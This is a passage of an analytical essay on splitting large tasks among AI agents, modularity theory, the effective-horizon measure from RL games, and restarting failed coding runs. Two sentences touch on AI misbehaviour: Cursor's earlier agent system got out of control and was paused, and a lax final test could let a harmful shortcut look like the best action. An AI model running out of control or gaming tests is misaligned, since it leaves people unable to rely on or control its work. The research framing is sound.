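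Carlini restored the split with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was in other files, and if it failed, recompiling some of the remainder with GCC narrowed the fault down. With one faulty file among 1,024, halving the candidates each time would find it in ten builds. The agents could now judge a few files at a time and work on different bugs, though the kernel itself was no simpler. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another search technique.

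Other problems were harder to divide among the agents. Part of Linux's startup code on x86 processors has to fit within 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so GCC compiles this part instead. Every instruction adds to the total, so the excess may not have come from any single file. New features and repairs also frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, and he thought the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

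### Newer builds

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) reports that Cursor, a programming-tools company, had agents rebuild the SQLite database program from its documentation. Planner agents divided the goal into pieces and handed them to worker agents. With the model Grok 4.5, this system passed 80% of a hidden test suite in four hours. Cursor's previous system got out of control on the same task, and the company paused it before its second hour.

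Several of Cursor's problems arose when different agents' work had to fit together. An earlier project, a web browser that Fortune (2026) called buggy and incomplete, relied on an integrator agent to resolve conflicts, but The Decoder reports that this agent created more bottlenecks than it removed. Two planners that didn't know about each other would also build the same concept in different ways, which Lin calls "split-brain design". Hyrax (2026), repeating Cursor's figures, links this fault to a contrast between 54 and nine crates (Rust packages). It also mentions a single file that 1,173 agents changed, causing 7,771 conflicts.

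Some of Cursor's runs used one model throughout, while others used a leading model to plan and a cheap one to do the work. Quality was similar in every mix, but costs varied enormously. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on the results, justifies the mixed runs on the grounds that only a few steps in a large task, such as dividing it up and settling the design, need the strongest model. The results suggest that cheap models are good enough for the workers' steps. They are weaker evidence that planning needs a strong model, because showing that would require runs in which a cheap planner did worse.

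In September 2026, dozens of agents and one researcher produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. By Anthropic's count, the proof has 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about 440 lines per theorem. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The Prove2Me platform solved this with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on.

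*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, two months later, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and they tracked it in a shared database. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the September proof.

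Proofs are unusually easy to divide in this way. To use a theorem, an agent needs to know only its statement, not how another agent proved it. The statement is an interface, meaning everything an agent working on one part has to know about another part.

### Watches, safes and rooms

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to explain the value of dividing work. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the subassembly in progress. If the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus finishes an attempt at a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, while Hora finishes a subassembly with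 probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

Hora needs 111 subassemblies for each watch (100 + 10 + 1). Tempus fits about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, including parts refitted after interruptions. Simon's estimate that Tempus takes 4,000 times as long is about twice too high, because he counted only five parts per attempt for Hora, when most attempts use all ten.

The watchmaker story is about limiting the damage from mistakes, since neither watchmaker has to look ahead. Simon's example of a safe is about choice. A lock with ten dials and 100 settings on each has 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar would have to try half of them on average, which is fifty billion billion. If each dial clicks at the correct setting, the average falls to 500 because the burglar can judge one dial at a time, much as GCC let the agents judge a few files at a time.

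Few real systems divide into separate parts as cleanly as the dials do. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. A building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside them is an example. Temperatures even out within each room in hours but take days to even out across the building. An engineer can therefore study each room separately over a few hours. Over several days, the engineer also needs to account for the other rooms, but one thermometer in each is enough.

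The size limit on Linux's startup code connects the parts of a compiler's output in a similarly loose way, because each function's size affects the others only through the total. An architect can sometimes handle such a limit by giving each part its own share of the total.

### Hiding decisions

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) proposes a rule for where to divide a program into modules, which Simon does not provide. The paper illustrates the rule with a small indexing program. The program lists each line of text once for every word in it, starting from that word, and sorts the results. The line "red wine glass" also appears as "wine glass red" and "glass red wine".

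One design has a module, or separately written part, for each stage of the work, such as reading the lines, rotating them and sorting them. In the other, each module hides a decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. Parnas lists five decisions that are likely to change and considers which modules a programmer would have to rewrite if each one did.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each is a stage | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
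|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping every line in main memory | All | One |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | One |
| Indexing the rotated lines instead of storing copies | Three | One |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | At least two | One |

Parnas concludes that designers should first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then hide each one in its own module. Designers can do this without knowing what the changes will be.

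Even so, Parnas got one interface wrong. It required the module that rotates the lines to deliver them in a particular order, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. Parnas noticed this only in hindsight and calls it a design error.

In *Design Rules* (2000), Baldwin and Clark use the term "design rules" for the decisions that everyone working on a system must settle first and then obey. Everything else stays inside a module, where its makers can change it without consulting anyone. They can try a new version of the module and keep it only if it is better than the old one. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, call the benefit of having this choice "option value".

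Suppose a team redesigns six modules, and each new version is equally likely to add or remove one unit of value. If the team can keep only the improvements, it gains three units on average. If the modules are so entangled that the team must accept or reject all six changes together, it gains only about 0.94 units on average. The team can get the larger gain by testing each redesign, without having to predict which ones will succeed.

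### Counting the combinations

Independence also limits how much an agent has to search. Thirty choices between two options give 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible designs. Suppose the choices fall into six independent modules of five choices each, and the agent has a reliable test for every module. It can try all 32 versions of each module separately, which takes 6 × 32 = 192 trials.

Now add three two-way choices about interfaces that affect every module. The agent may have to repeat the 192 trials for each of the eight combinations of interfaces, for a total of 1,536. With k shared choices and m modules of c choices each, the largest number of trials is

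2ᵏ × m × 2ᶜ.

A seventh module would add 256 trials, while a fourth shared choice would add 1,536. With fifteen shared choices, the six modules could take 6.3 million trials. These are upper limits for an agent that searches blindly, and an agent with relevant experience would need far fewer trials.

The choices also differ in depth. If the agent makes one choice per step and tests each module as soon as it is complete, no choice inside a module needs more than five steps of lookahead. A bad interface might not cause trouble until the agent tests the last module, so the first interface choice can have a depth of 33. If the fault always shows up in the first module the agent builds, the depth is only eight. With good module tests, then, the only deep decisions are about interfaces, and testing the interfaces early makes these shallower too.

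### How modular real programs are

The count of 192 relies on modules that don't affect each other. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* compares how closely Linux and the Mozilla web browser meet this condition by mapping the dependencies between their parts. Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla, but a deliberate redesign then made Mozilla more modular than Linux.

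In *The Architecture of Complex Systems*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2010) examined 1,286 releases of 19 programs. They counted a dependency whenever code in one file called a function in another. They also followed chains of calls, because if file A calls B and B calls C, a change to C could affect A. They assigned a file to the program's core if it depended on many other files and many other files depended on it, directly or indirectly. About 80% of the releases had a core, and the median release had 8.3% of its files there.

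The core files were often scattered through the program. Linux 2.1.0 had 65, in seven of its ten main folders. If a manager gave each agent one folder, most agents would have some core files, and their changes could affect one another's work.

The researchers also compared five pairs of programs of similar size that did similar jobs. The table shows the share of each program's files that are in its core.

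| Type of program | Open-source product | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 0% | 69.6% |
| Word processor | 0% | 46.1% |
| Spreadsheet | 25.8% | 57.3% |
| Operating system | 7.3% | 24.7% |
| Database | 0% | 48.8% |

MacCormack and colleagues think the way developers are organised may explain part of the difference, since open-source contributors usually work far apart and commercial teams work together. Five pairs are too few to establish the cause, but they show that programs for the same kind of job can differ greatly in how entangled they are. Knowing what a program has to do is therefore not enough to tell how many deep decisions it will involve.

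Function calls are only a rough measure of how parts of a program affect each other. A call counts as a dependency even if the interface keeps changes inside the function from ever affecting the caller. But two files that both assume American date formats count as independent if no chain of calls connects them.

Records of actual changes are more direct evidence. Earlier studies cited by MacCormack and colleagues found that tightly coupled components had more defects, changed more often and cost more to maintain. The 7,771 conflicts in one of Cursor's files show the same problem among agents, because each conflict came from overlapping work assigned to different agents. They don't show how much of the overlap was unavoidable, since dividing the work better might have kept most of those agents out of the file.

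### Finding the division

All this assumes that somebody has already found a good division, which may itself take a lot of foresight. Blind search would be impractical because there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to sort 30 choices into six groups of five, roughly 100 million times the number of designs the agent would have to try without a division.

Measuring which choices interact takes much less work. If each design gets a numerical score, an agent needs to score only 466 designs: one starting design, the 30 that differ from it by one change and the 435 that differ by two. Two choices are independent if changing both shifts the score by the sum of their separate effects. This works if the scores are precise and no interaction appears only when three or more choices change together. The agent learns very little if it can see only whether the whole program works, as with the Linux kernel before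 Carlini brought in GCC.

Usually, though, the agent can use an existing way of dividing the task. Simon says people reduce trial and error through previous experience and through feedback from what they try. Textbooks have long explained how to divide a compiler into parts, and Carlini also specified some of the design, including the type of intermediate code the compiler should use for optimisation. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the result. Willison reports that Lattner was generally impressed, but concluded that AI coding automates implementation and so makes design more important.

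The other builds also had existing work to follow. SQLite has detailed public documentation, and Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In the September formalisation, agents could split statements into smaller ones, so they probably did much of the detailed splitting, but mathematicians had already worked out the main route. For the November run, people chose the 60 main statements.

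When a division of the work failed, people generally repaired it after seeing what went wrong. Carlini introduced the GCC comparison after the agents got stuck, and Anthropic moved to Prove2Me after its early attempts had failed. Fixing a division after it fails takes less foresight than getting it right at the start, although changing an interface can require a lot of rework once other code depends on it. The GCC comparison was possible only because a working C compiler already existed.

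None of these agents had to divide a problem that nobody had divided before. An agent facing such a problem would have no tested interfaces to copy, so it would have to predict how its own interfaces would work or build enough of the system to find out.

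## Measuring lookahead in 155 game environments

An agent choosing an untested interface needs a way to judge what will follow from each option. Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon measures how hard this judgement is by the number of trials it takes. They devised it to explain why reinforcement learning works on many games where, in theory, it should fail.

In a game with A possible actions at each of T steps, there are Aᵀ complete sequences of actions. If only one sequence earns a reward and the algorithm has no information about which one, it has to play about half of them to have an even chance of finding it, which takes T × Aᵀ/2 steps. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, this comes to about 10²⁵ steps, but two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each need fewer than 1.5 million.

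### How GORP chooses an action

To study this gap, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. To choose its first action, GORP lists every possible sequence of k actions. It plays each sequence m times from the start of the game, acting at random after the k actions until the game ends, and averages the total rewards. It then takes the sequence with the highest average and keeps only its first action. To choose the second action, GORP replays the first and repeats the procedure from there, and so on to the last step.

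In Freeway, with k = 1 and m = 100, GORP would try each of the three possible moves, follow each with 100 random games, and keep the move with the best average score. With k = 2, it would do the same for all nine pairs of moves.

There are Aᵏ sequences, each played m times for up to T steps, and GORP repeats this for T decisions. The total is therefore

T² × Aᵏ × m

steps of play. Both k and m add to the work, so the effective horizon H combines them:

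H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + log_A(m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The logarithm converts rollouts into the same unit as depth. With four actions, 64 rollouts of each action and one rollout of every four-step sequence both take 256 games, so both count as an effective horizon of four. With the best choice of k and m, GORP needs T² × Aᴴ steps. The exponent is now H instead of the full length T, so GORP needs far fewer steps when H is much smaller than T.

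Late rewards do not necessarily increase H. Suppose every correct action in a 100-step game earns a point, but the player receives all the points at the end. Random rollouts run to the end of the game, so they give the same totals as if the points had arrived immediately. A game that rewards only a perfect sequence of actions is hard, because random play will almost never produce one.

### What the games showed

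Calculating the effective horizon requires knowing the best action in every state, so Laidlaw and colleagues computed every reachable state of 155 short games. The games were 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves through rooms on a grid. Each game lasts between 10 and 200 steps, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

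In 104 of the 155 games, an agent could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest average reward under random play. PPO, which gradually adjusts a neural network towards actions that earned more reward, solved 80 of those 104 games within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

These greedy choices still take the future into account, because each action's value is averaged over random games played to the end. The result shows that this average is often enough to identify the best action.

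The table gives two measures of depth for some of the games. The first is the lookahead an agent needs if it counts only the points it scores within that lookahead. The second is the lookahead it needs if it also knows the average result of random play from each position it reaches.

| Game | Steps | Depth counting only points within the lookahead | Depth with random-play values | Upper bound on H |
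|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, an easy level | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chaser, a hard level | 20 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Freeway | 70 | 66 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Freeway | 100 | 67 | 39 | 55.4 |
| Freeway | 200 | 150 | 3 | 30.3 |
| Breakout | 200 | 108 | 105 | 114.9 |
| MiniGrid, six rooms in a row | 100 | 46 | 1 | 24.8 |

The same 70-step version of Freeway has a depth of 66 with one evaluator and 1 with the other. The nominal horizon is also a poor guide to depth. Jumper and Chaser both last 20 steps but have depths at opposite extremes. Freeway's depth with random-play values falls from 39 to 3 when the game is twice as long. This drop may occur because stopping the game at step 100 makes a last crossing depend on an exact series of moves.

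The effective horizon also predicted how many training steps PPO needed. Among the games PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The effective horizon correctly predicted whether PPO would solve a game 86% of the time. The worst-case formula was right 63% of the time, hardly better than the 61% from always predicting success.

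But the effective horizon does not account for generalisation, which is applying what works in one state to similar states. In a 30-step version of Pong, GORP needed over 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the neural networks learned how to hit the ball and then reused that skill, whereas GORP has to work out every hit separately. Language models generalise far more than these small networks, so the formula would probably overstate how much trial and error they need.

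### Games with an element of chance

GORP produces a fixed list of moves, which is of little use if the same moves can lead to different outcomes. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They changed the 155 games so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the player's previous action. In more than half of these games, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result.

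Their new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the value of each action from the states it has seen. It can then handle states it has never visited. To measure difficulty without reference to GORP, the researchers replaced the number of rollouts with a quantity based on the gap between actions:

H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + log_A(1/Δ²)

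Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best, after k − 1 steps of lookahead have improved the random-play values. If rewards run from 0 to 1, 1/Δ² is 100 for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. The gap is squared because making an average ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples.

| Algorithm | Games solved, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
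| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL never looked more than five steps ahead before relying on random-play values. It solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. This is good evidence that the original result did not depend on the games being perfectly predictable. The researchers helped SQIRL by tuning its settings for each game, and they present it as a tool for understanding other algorithms.

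### Ten steps and two actions

A small example shows how much the starting policy matters. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and gives a reward only if all ten are correct. The agent has to determine which first action is correct.

After the correct first action, random play gets the other nine right with probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, and after the wrong one it never succeeds. A single success would therefore identify the correct first action, but the agent would need about 1,800 rollouts starting with that action for a 97% chance of seeing one.

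Now replace random play with a policy that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. From a correct first step it succeeds with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The chance that at least one of seven rollouts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁷ ≈ 0.97.

With the better policy, seven rollouts are as reliable as 1,800 with random play. If random play were also limited to seven rollouts per sequence, it would need nine steps of exhaustive lookahead to match the reliability that the better policy reaches with one. The formal definition of the effective horizon requires an even chance of getting all ten steps right. By that definition, the horizon falls from about nine to below three if GORP chooses at random when two actions tie.

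Laidlaw and colleagues tested the same idea in 82 of their games by giving PPO a trained starting policy. The Atari policy had learned to imitate recordings of human players, and the Procgen policy had trained on other levels. The effective horizon accurately predicted how much the starting policy changed the amount of training PPO needed.

Partial credit can help almost as much as a good policy. If the ten-step task pays one point for each correct action, random play averages 5.5 points after the right first action and 4.5 after the wrong one. About 18 rollouts of each action are enough to identify the better one about 97% of the time, even if the points are awarded only at the end.

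The calculation for the 90% policy holds only if its errors are independent. A policy that is right on nine steps but always makes the same mistake at step six will never succeed, however many rollouts it gets. The earlier examples of tasks on which every run fails suggest that language-model agents repeat mistakes in this way. A high average accuracy per step therefore doesn't guarantee that a few rollouts will reveal the best action.

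### Why the measure does not transfer directly

The games have between 3 and 18 possible actions. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) formally defines a language-model agent's action as a whole sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary. (The paper's "effective action horizon" is the total number of tokens the agent generates and does not measure lookahead.) With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token commands, far too many for GORP to try. The formula also stops making sense, because with A that large, a thousand rollouts would add only 0.03 to the effective horizon.

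An agent can get around this by considering only a few promising actions. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a planner that prompts a model for its K best actions, uses a second model to predict the result of each, and then has the first model choose. This takes K + 2 model calls per step, so an agent considering five candidates makes seven calls instead of one. The planner also looks only one step ahead. Considering five candidates at each of ten steps would produce almost ten million sequences. If the best action is not among the candidates, the planner cannot choose it, however far ahead it looks.

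Rollouts also take much longer when a language model chooses the moves. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters to play the puzzle games 2048 and Sokoban. The model took three to six seconds to choose a move, whereas a random player could finish over 1,000 rollouts of 2048 in under three seconds. At four seconds per move, the model would need more than four days to run 1,000 rollouts of 100 moves one after another.

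Yu and colleagues therefore used random rollouts to estimate how good each position was during training. For a model already trained on examples from a search algorithm, this raised the average score in 2048 from 3,335 to 4,504. Random rollouts give useful estimates in 2048 because even careless moves merge some tiles and earn points. Random keystrokes almost never repair a program, so in a coding task nearly every action would have an estimated value of zero. Rollouts for coding tasks have to come from a competent agent, which makes them slow.

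Restarting a coding agent partway through a task is harder than restarting a game because the agent's messages don't contain the whole state of the machine, which includes files, installed packages and running processes. For *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this state by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container and comparing the results with the original. They succeeded for 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed from one run to the next.

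Pass-or-fail scoring causes a less obvious problem. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in any predictable task that pays only for reaching a goal, acting greedily on random-play values is optimal, so k = 1 is always enough. An action that leaves success possible has some chance of succeeding under random play, and an action that rules success out has none. All 33 MiniGrid puzzles are of this kind. Their difficulty appears entirely in the number of rollouts:

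H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T)/p)

Here p is the lowest chance that random play succeeds after any action that leaves success possible. The six-room puzzle has a depth of one, but its effective horizon may be as high as 24.8 because random play rarely gets through all the doors.

Most coding benchmarks are also pass-or-fail, so k alone could not distinguish making a one-line fix from writing a new operating system. The definition of a correct action would also be too generous. An agent that deletes an important file can still succeed if it has enough steps left to restore the file and finish the task, so the deletion would count as optimal. A useful measure for agents has to compare how likely success is after each action, not only whether it is possible.

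### The triviality problem

With a perfect evaluator, every decision is one step deep. If Q*(s, a) is the best result attainable after taking action a in state s, every optimal policy chooses an action with the highest Q*, whether the task is chess or copying a file. Chess is still deep, because calculating Q* would require working through the rest of the game.

The same construction works for bad policies. If the action an agent takes in each state scores 1 and every other action scores 0, the agent is greedy under that score. Observing an agent's choices therefore can't show that it is greedy in any interesting sense.

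The opposite claim, that a task defeats greedy agents, depends just as much on the evaluator. Wang and colleagues also prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that simulating one more step is enough to choose correctly in the environment mentioned earlier, where a greedy agent earns nothing. A greedy agent's loss can therefore be arbitrarily large even when one more step of lookahead would avoid it.

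Decision depth is meaningful only if researchers choose the evaluator before they see the results and the evaluator does not look ahead itself. The number of tests that currently pass is a reasonable choice, but a model's rating after ten minutes of written reasoning is not, because the model may have worked through the next thirty steps in that time. Random play is a good evaluator for games because it contains no knowledge of how to win.

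Rollouts by the agent itself are less neutral, because as the agent approaches perfect play, their average result approaches Q* and the measured depth of every decision falls to one. This would happen whether the agent had memorised the answers or searched thoroughly inside its network at every step.

### A protocol for language-model agents

Researchers could still estimate decision depth for a particular agent and evaluator by combining GORP's comparison of actions with the restarts that Shen and colleagues used. The agent's own rollouts would show which action is better in the long run, and a simple, separate evaluator would show how soon the difference becomes visible.

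1. Before running anything, fix the agent, its budget, what counts as a step and the evaluator. A step could be one tool call, and the evaluator could be the share of visible tests that pass.
2. Pick decisions at random from both successful and failed runs, and save the state of the machine at each.
3. Sample five different next actions from the agent, and add one from a stronger agent or a person in case the agent has missed the best option.
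4. Play eight rollouts to the end after each action. If the action with the most successes also has the highest evaluator score after one step, record a depth of one.
5. Otherwise, compare the most successful action with the one the evaluator prefers, or can't distinguish from it. Play 32 new rollouts after each. If their success rates differ clearly, record the smallest number of steps after which the evaluator ranks the better action higher and continues to do so.

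The last step needs new rollouts because the action that does best in a small trial has often done so by chance. When Shen and colleagues repeated sets of eight continuations from the same points, the success rate usually stayed about the same but in one case differed by 0.38. With 32 rollouts per action, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.09, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.125. The protocol can therefore detect a difference of 0.25 or more, but detecting 0.1 would take about 200 rollouts per action.

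If the two success rates don't differ clearly, the choice probably matters little, and the researchers should record that instead of a depth. Many decisions in a long task may be like this.

For the storage layout choice described at the start, the protocol would give the same depths as before, 480 with the small tests as the evaluator and about 30 with a rough load test.

The protocol requires 48 rollouts for a decision that ends at the fourth step and 112 for one that goes to the fifth, so twenty decisions would require at most 2,240. That would cost about $4,500 at $2 per rollout, or about $45,000 at $20 per rollout for a long task. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations to trace the chance of success through a single failed run, so the cost is not unusually high compared with existing work. Scoring the intermediate positions adds little to the cost because the same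 rollouts provide them.

The estimate can go wrong in several ways. If researchers leave out runs whose state they can't rebuild, the sample will favour tidy, predictable tasks. If the final test passes bad work, a harmful shortcut will look like the best action. The protocol can also miss an important choice if the agent is too weak to exploit it. For example, an agent that can't finish a program with the better storage layout will fail with either layout, so the protocol will record that the choice doesn't matter. Repeating the rollouts with a stronger agent would reveal this mistake.

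Reporting exact depths would also suggest more precision than the data allow. In simulations based on their measured runs, Shen and colleagues found that their full procedure identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. A study of decision depth would do better to report, for each evaluator, how many decisions fall into broad bands, such as one step, two to ten steps, and more than ten.

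## Restarting failed coding runs from every step

The protocol above compares several actions at one decision, whereas Shen and colleagues examined whole failed runs to find the step at which the agent went wrong. At many points in each run, they rebuilt the machine state, let the agent continue from it repeatedly, and counted how often it succeeded.

### A small curve worked out by hand

The prefix value is the agent's probability of success from a given point in its run, with only the steps it has left. It starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and is zero at the end of a failed run. The value drop at a step is the prefix value before the step minus the prefix value after it, so the drops in a failed run add up to the starting value.

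Suppose an agent fails to fix the calendar library described earlier. A researcher rebuilds the state after each step and lets the agent continue eight times from each one.

| Step | Successes out of 8 | Prefix value | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0.75 | |
| 1. Runs a script that reproduces the crash | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2. Reads the date parser and decides that the fault is there | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
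| 3. Edits the parser | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4. Runs the tests, one of which fails | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5. Edits the parser again | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 6. Submits the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decisive step is step 2, where the agent's chance of success drops the most. The point of no return is step 5, the earliest point after which that chance stays close to zero. Someone reading the log would probably blame the bad edit at step 3 or notice the failing test at step 4, but by then the agent had already lost most of its chance of success.

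Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if the largest drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion if it accounts for less. Here the largest drop is 0.50 out of a total loss of 0.75, or 67%, so the failure is a cliff. If the number of successes had fallen by one at every step, from six to zero, each drop would account for a sixth of the loss and the failure would be erosion.

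An agent that fails all eight continuations could still have a true success rate of up to about 25%. The researchers therefore used 24 continuations to establish a point of no return. They required 95% confidence that the success rate was below 15%, which meant that all 24 had to fail.

### Which failures have a curve

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. It attempted each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times, with at most 100 steps per attempt.

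The agent solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. On another 24, it succeeded only once or failed only once. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the remaining 21 tasks, where the agent had succeeded between two and six times. This makes sense because on a task the agent never solves, the prefix value starts near zero and can't fall.

The curves therefore describe only failures on tasks that the agent can often solve. Any task with a deep decision that this agent always gets wrong is among the 28 that have no curve, so the study can't show how common such decisions are.

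For each failed run, the researchers first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. They looked more closely wherever the value fell by at least 0.25, then raised the number of continuations to 32 on either side of the largest drop. This procedure used an average of 331 continuations per run. They repeated the study with a weaker agent that ran Qwen3.5-9B.

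| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all attempts | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs with a curve | 47 | 60 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosion | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the decisive step | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |

One of the cliffs occurred in a run where the agent was trying to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After step 5, when the agent had read the code for one class, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different class because it had decided that the fault must be there, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search changed no files, so the drop in success came from the wrong diagnosis.

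A run on SymPy, an algebra library, is an example of erosion. Six of eight continuations started after step 5 succeeded. In the original run, the agent then spent more than twenty steps on a wrong idea about which function caused the bug, and its chance of success gradually disappeared. No single step accounted for more than 20% of the loss.

### Cliffs, erosion and the timing of mistakes

Most of these failures involved several steps that each made success less likely without ruling it out. The large share of erosion is evidence against the simplest model of a long task, in which one mistake ruins everything and every failure is a cliff.

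The exact shares are uncertain. In simulations, the method recognised 79% of simple cliffs and mistook 1% of erosions for cliffs. At those rates, the 17 cliffs observed among the 47 runs would correspond to about 21 real ones.

Some of the erosion may also come from running out of steps rather than from bad choices, because each continuation had only the steps that remained in the original run. Of the 47 runs, 18 had reached the 100-step limit. Excluding those leaves 12 cliffs and 17 erosions. The problem is worse for the weaker agent, which ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations.

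Decisive steps came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. If an agent had a 50% chance of success and the same risk of a fatal mistake at every step, the median first fatal mistake would come at 41%. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. This fits the earlier suggestion that a higher risk of fatal mistakes early in a run could help explain why 80% time horizons are so much shorter than 50% ones, but 21 tasks are too few to settle the question.

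Reads made up about 81% of the decisive steps and 75% of all steps. Decisive steps were therefore only slightly more likely to be reads than steps in general, so the 81% figure doesn't show that reading is especially dangerous.

### Why reading the log misses the drop

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each failed run and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the decisive step. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the curves often place the decisive step a few steps too early or too late.

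A more direct check measured the prefix value just before and just after each step that a judge had marked. The value did not drop at 66% of the 162 marked steps, and it dropped by 0.2 or more at only nine. The other steps may still have been harmful, because a small drop is easy to miss with 16 continuations on each side, and 43 of the marked steps came after the point of no return, when the prefix value was already too low to fall much.

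The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also each marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. They may have been right, since an agent can make a mistake and repair it. A human engineer was more cautious about marking mistakes in successful runs, but only 2 of the engineer's 23 labels on failed runs were on the decisive step.

Reading a log is therefore a poor way to find where an agent lost its chance of succeeding. This also weakens the earlier evidence from METR's failed runs, because researchers classified those runs by reading them.

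### What a well-timed restart gains

Shen and colleagues define a run's restart point as the first step at which starting the task again, using only the number of steps left, has a success rate at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They calculate that restarting failed runs at this point would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57.

The calculation assumes that the controller, the program that decides when to restart, has access to the prefix values and never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Without that information, restarting every run at step 10 lowered expected success by 0.07, and restarting at the steps the judges had marked lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. The gain also applies to only 21 of the 150 tasks, so it would raise the agent's overall success rate by only about two percentage points.

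The researchers carried out 240 real restarts, eight for each of 30 failed runs. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. But in 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step zero, where restarting and continuing are the same. In the paper's results for individual runs, fresh attempts succeeded 26% of the time in those 13 cases, compared with 27% for continuing, a difference well within chance. In the other 17, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing. Restarting can therefore help a lot when the controller detects that the prefix value has fallen.

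### Early behaviour barely predicts success

Controllers rarely know this. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs by four combinations of model and agent software. They paired successful and failed attempts at the same task and measured how often a predictor scored the successful one higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

After 20,000 tokens, the predictors were right about 50% of the time, both the simple models based on counts of the agent's actions and a small language model that the researchers had trained on the text of the runs. Yet by then the agent had already run a test in 88% of the runs in the main collection and edited code in a third. Accuracy rose to 54% after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

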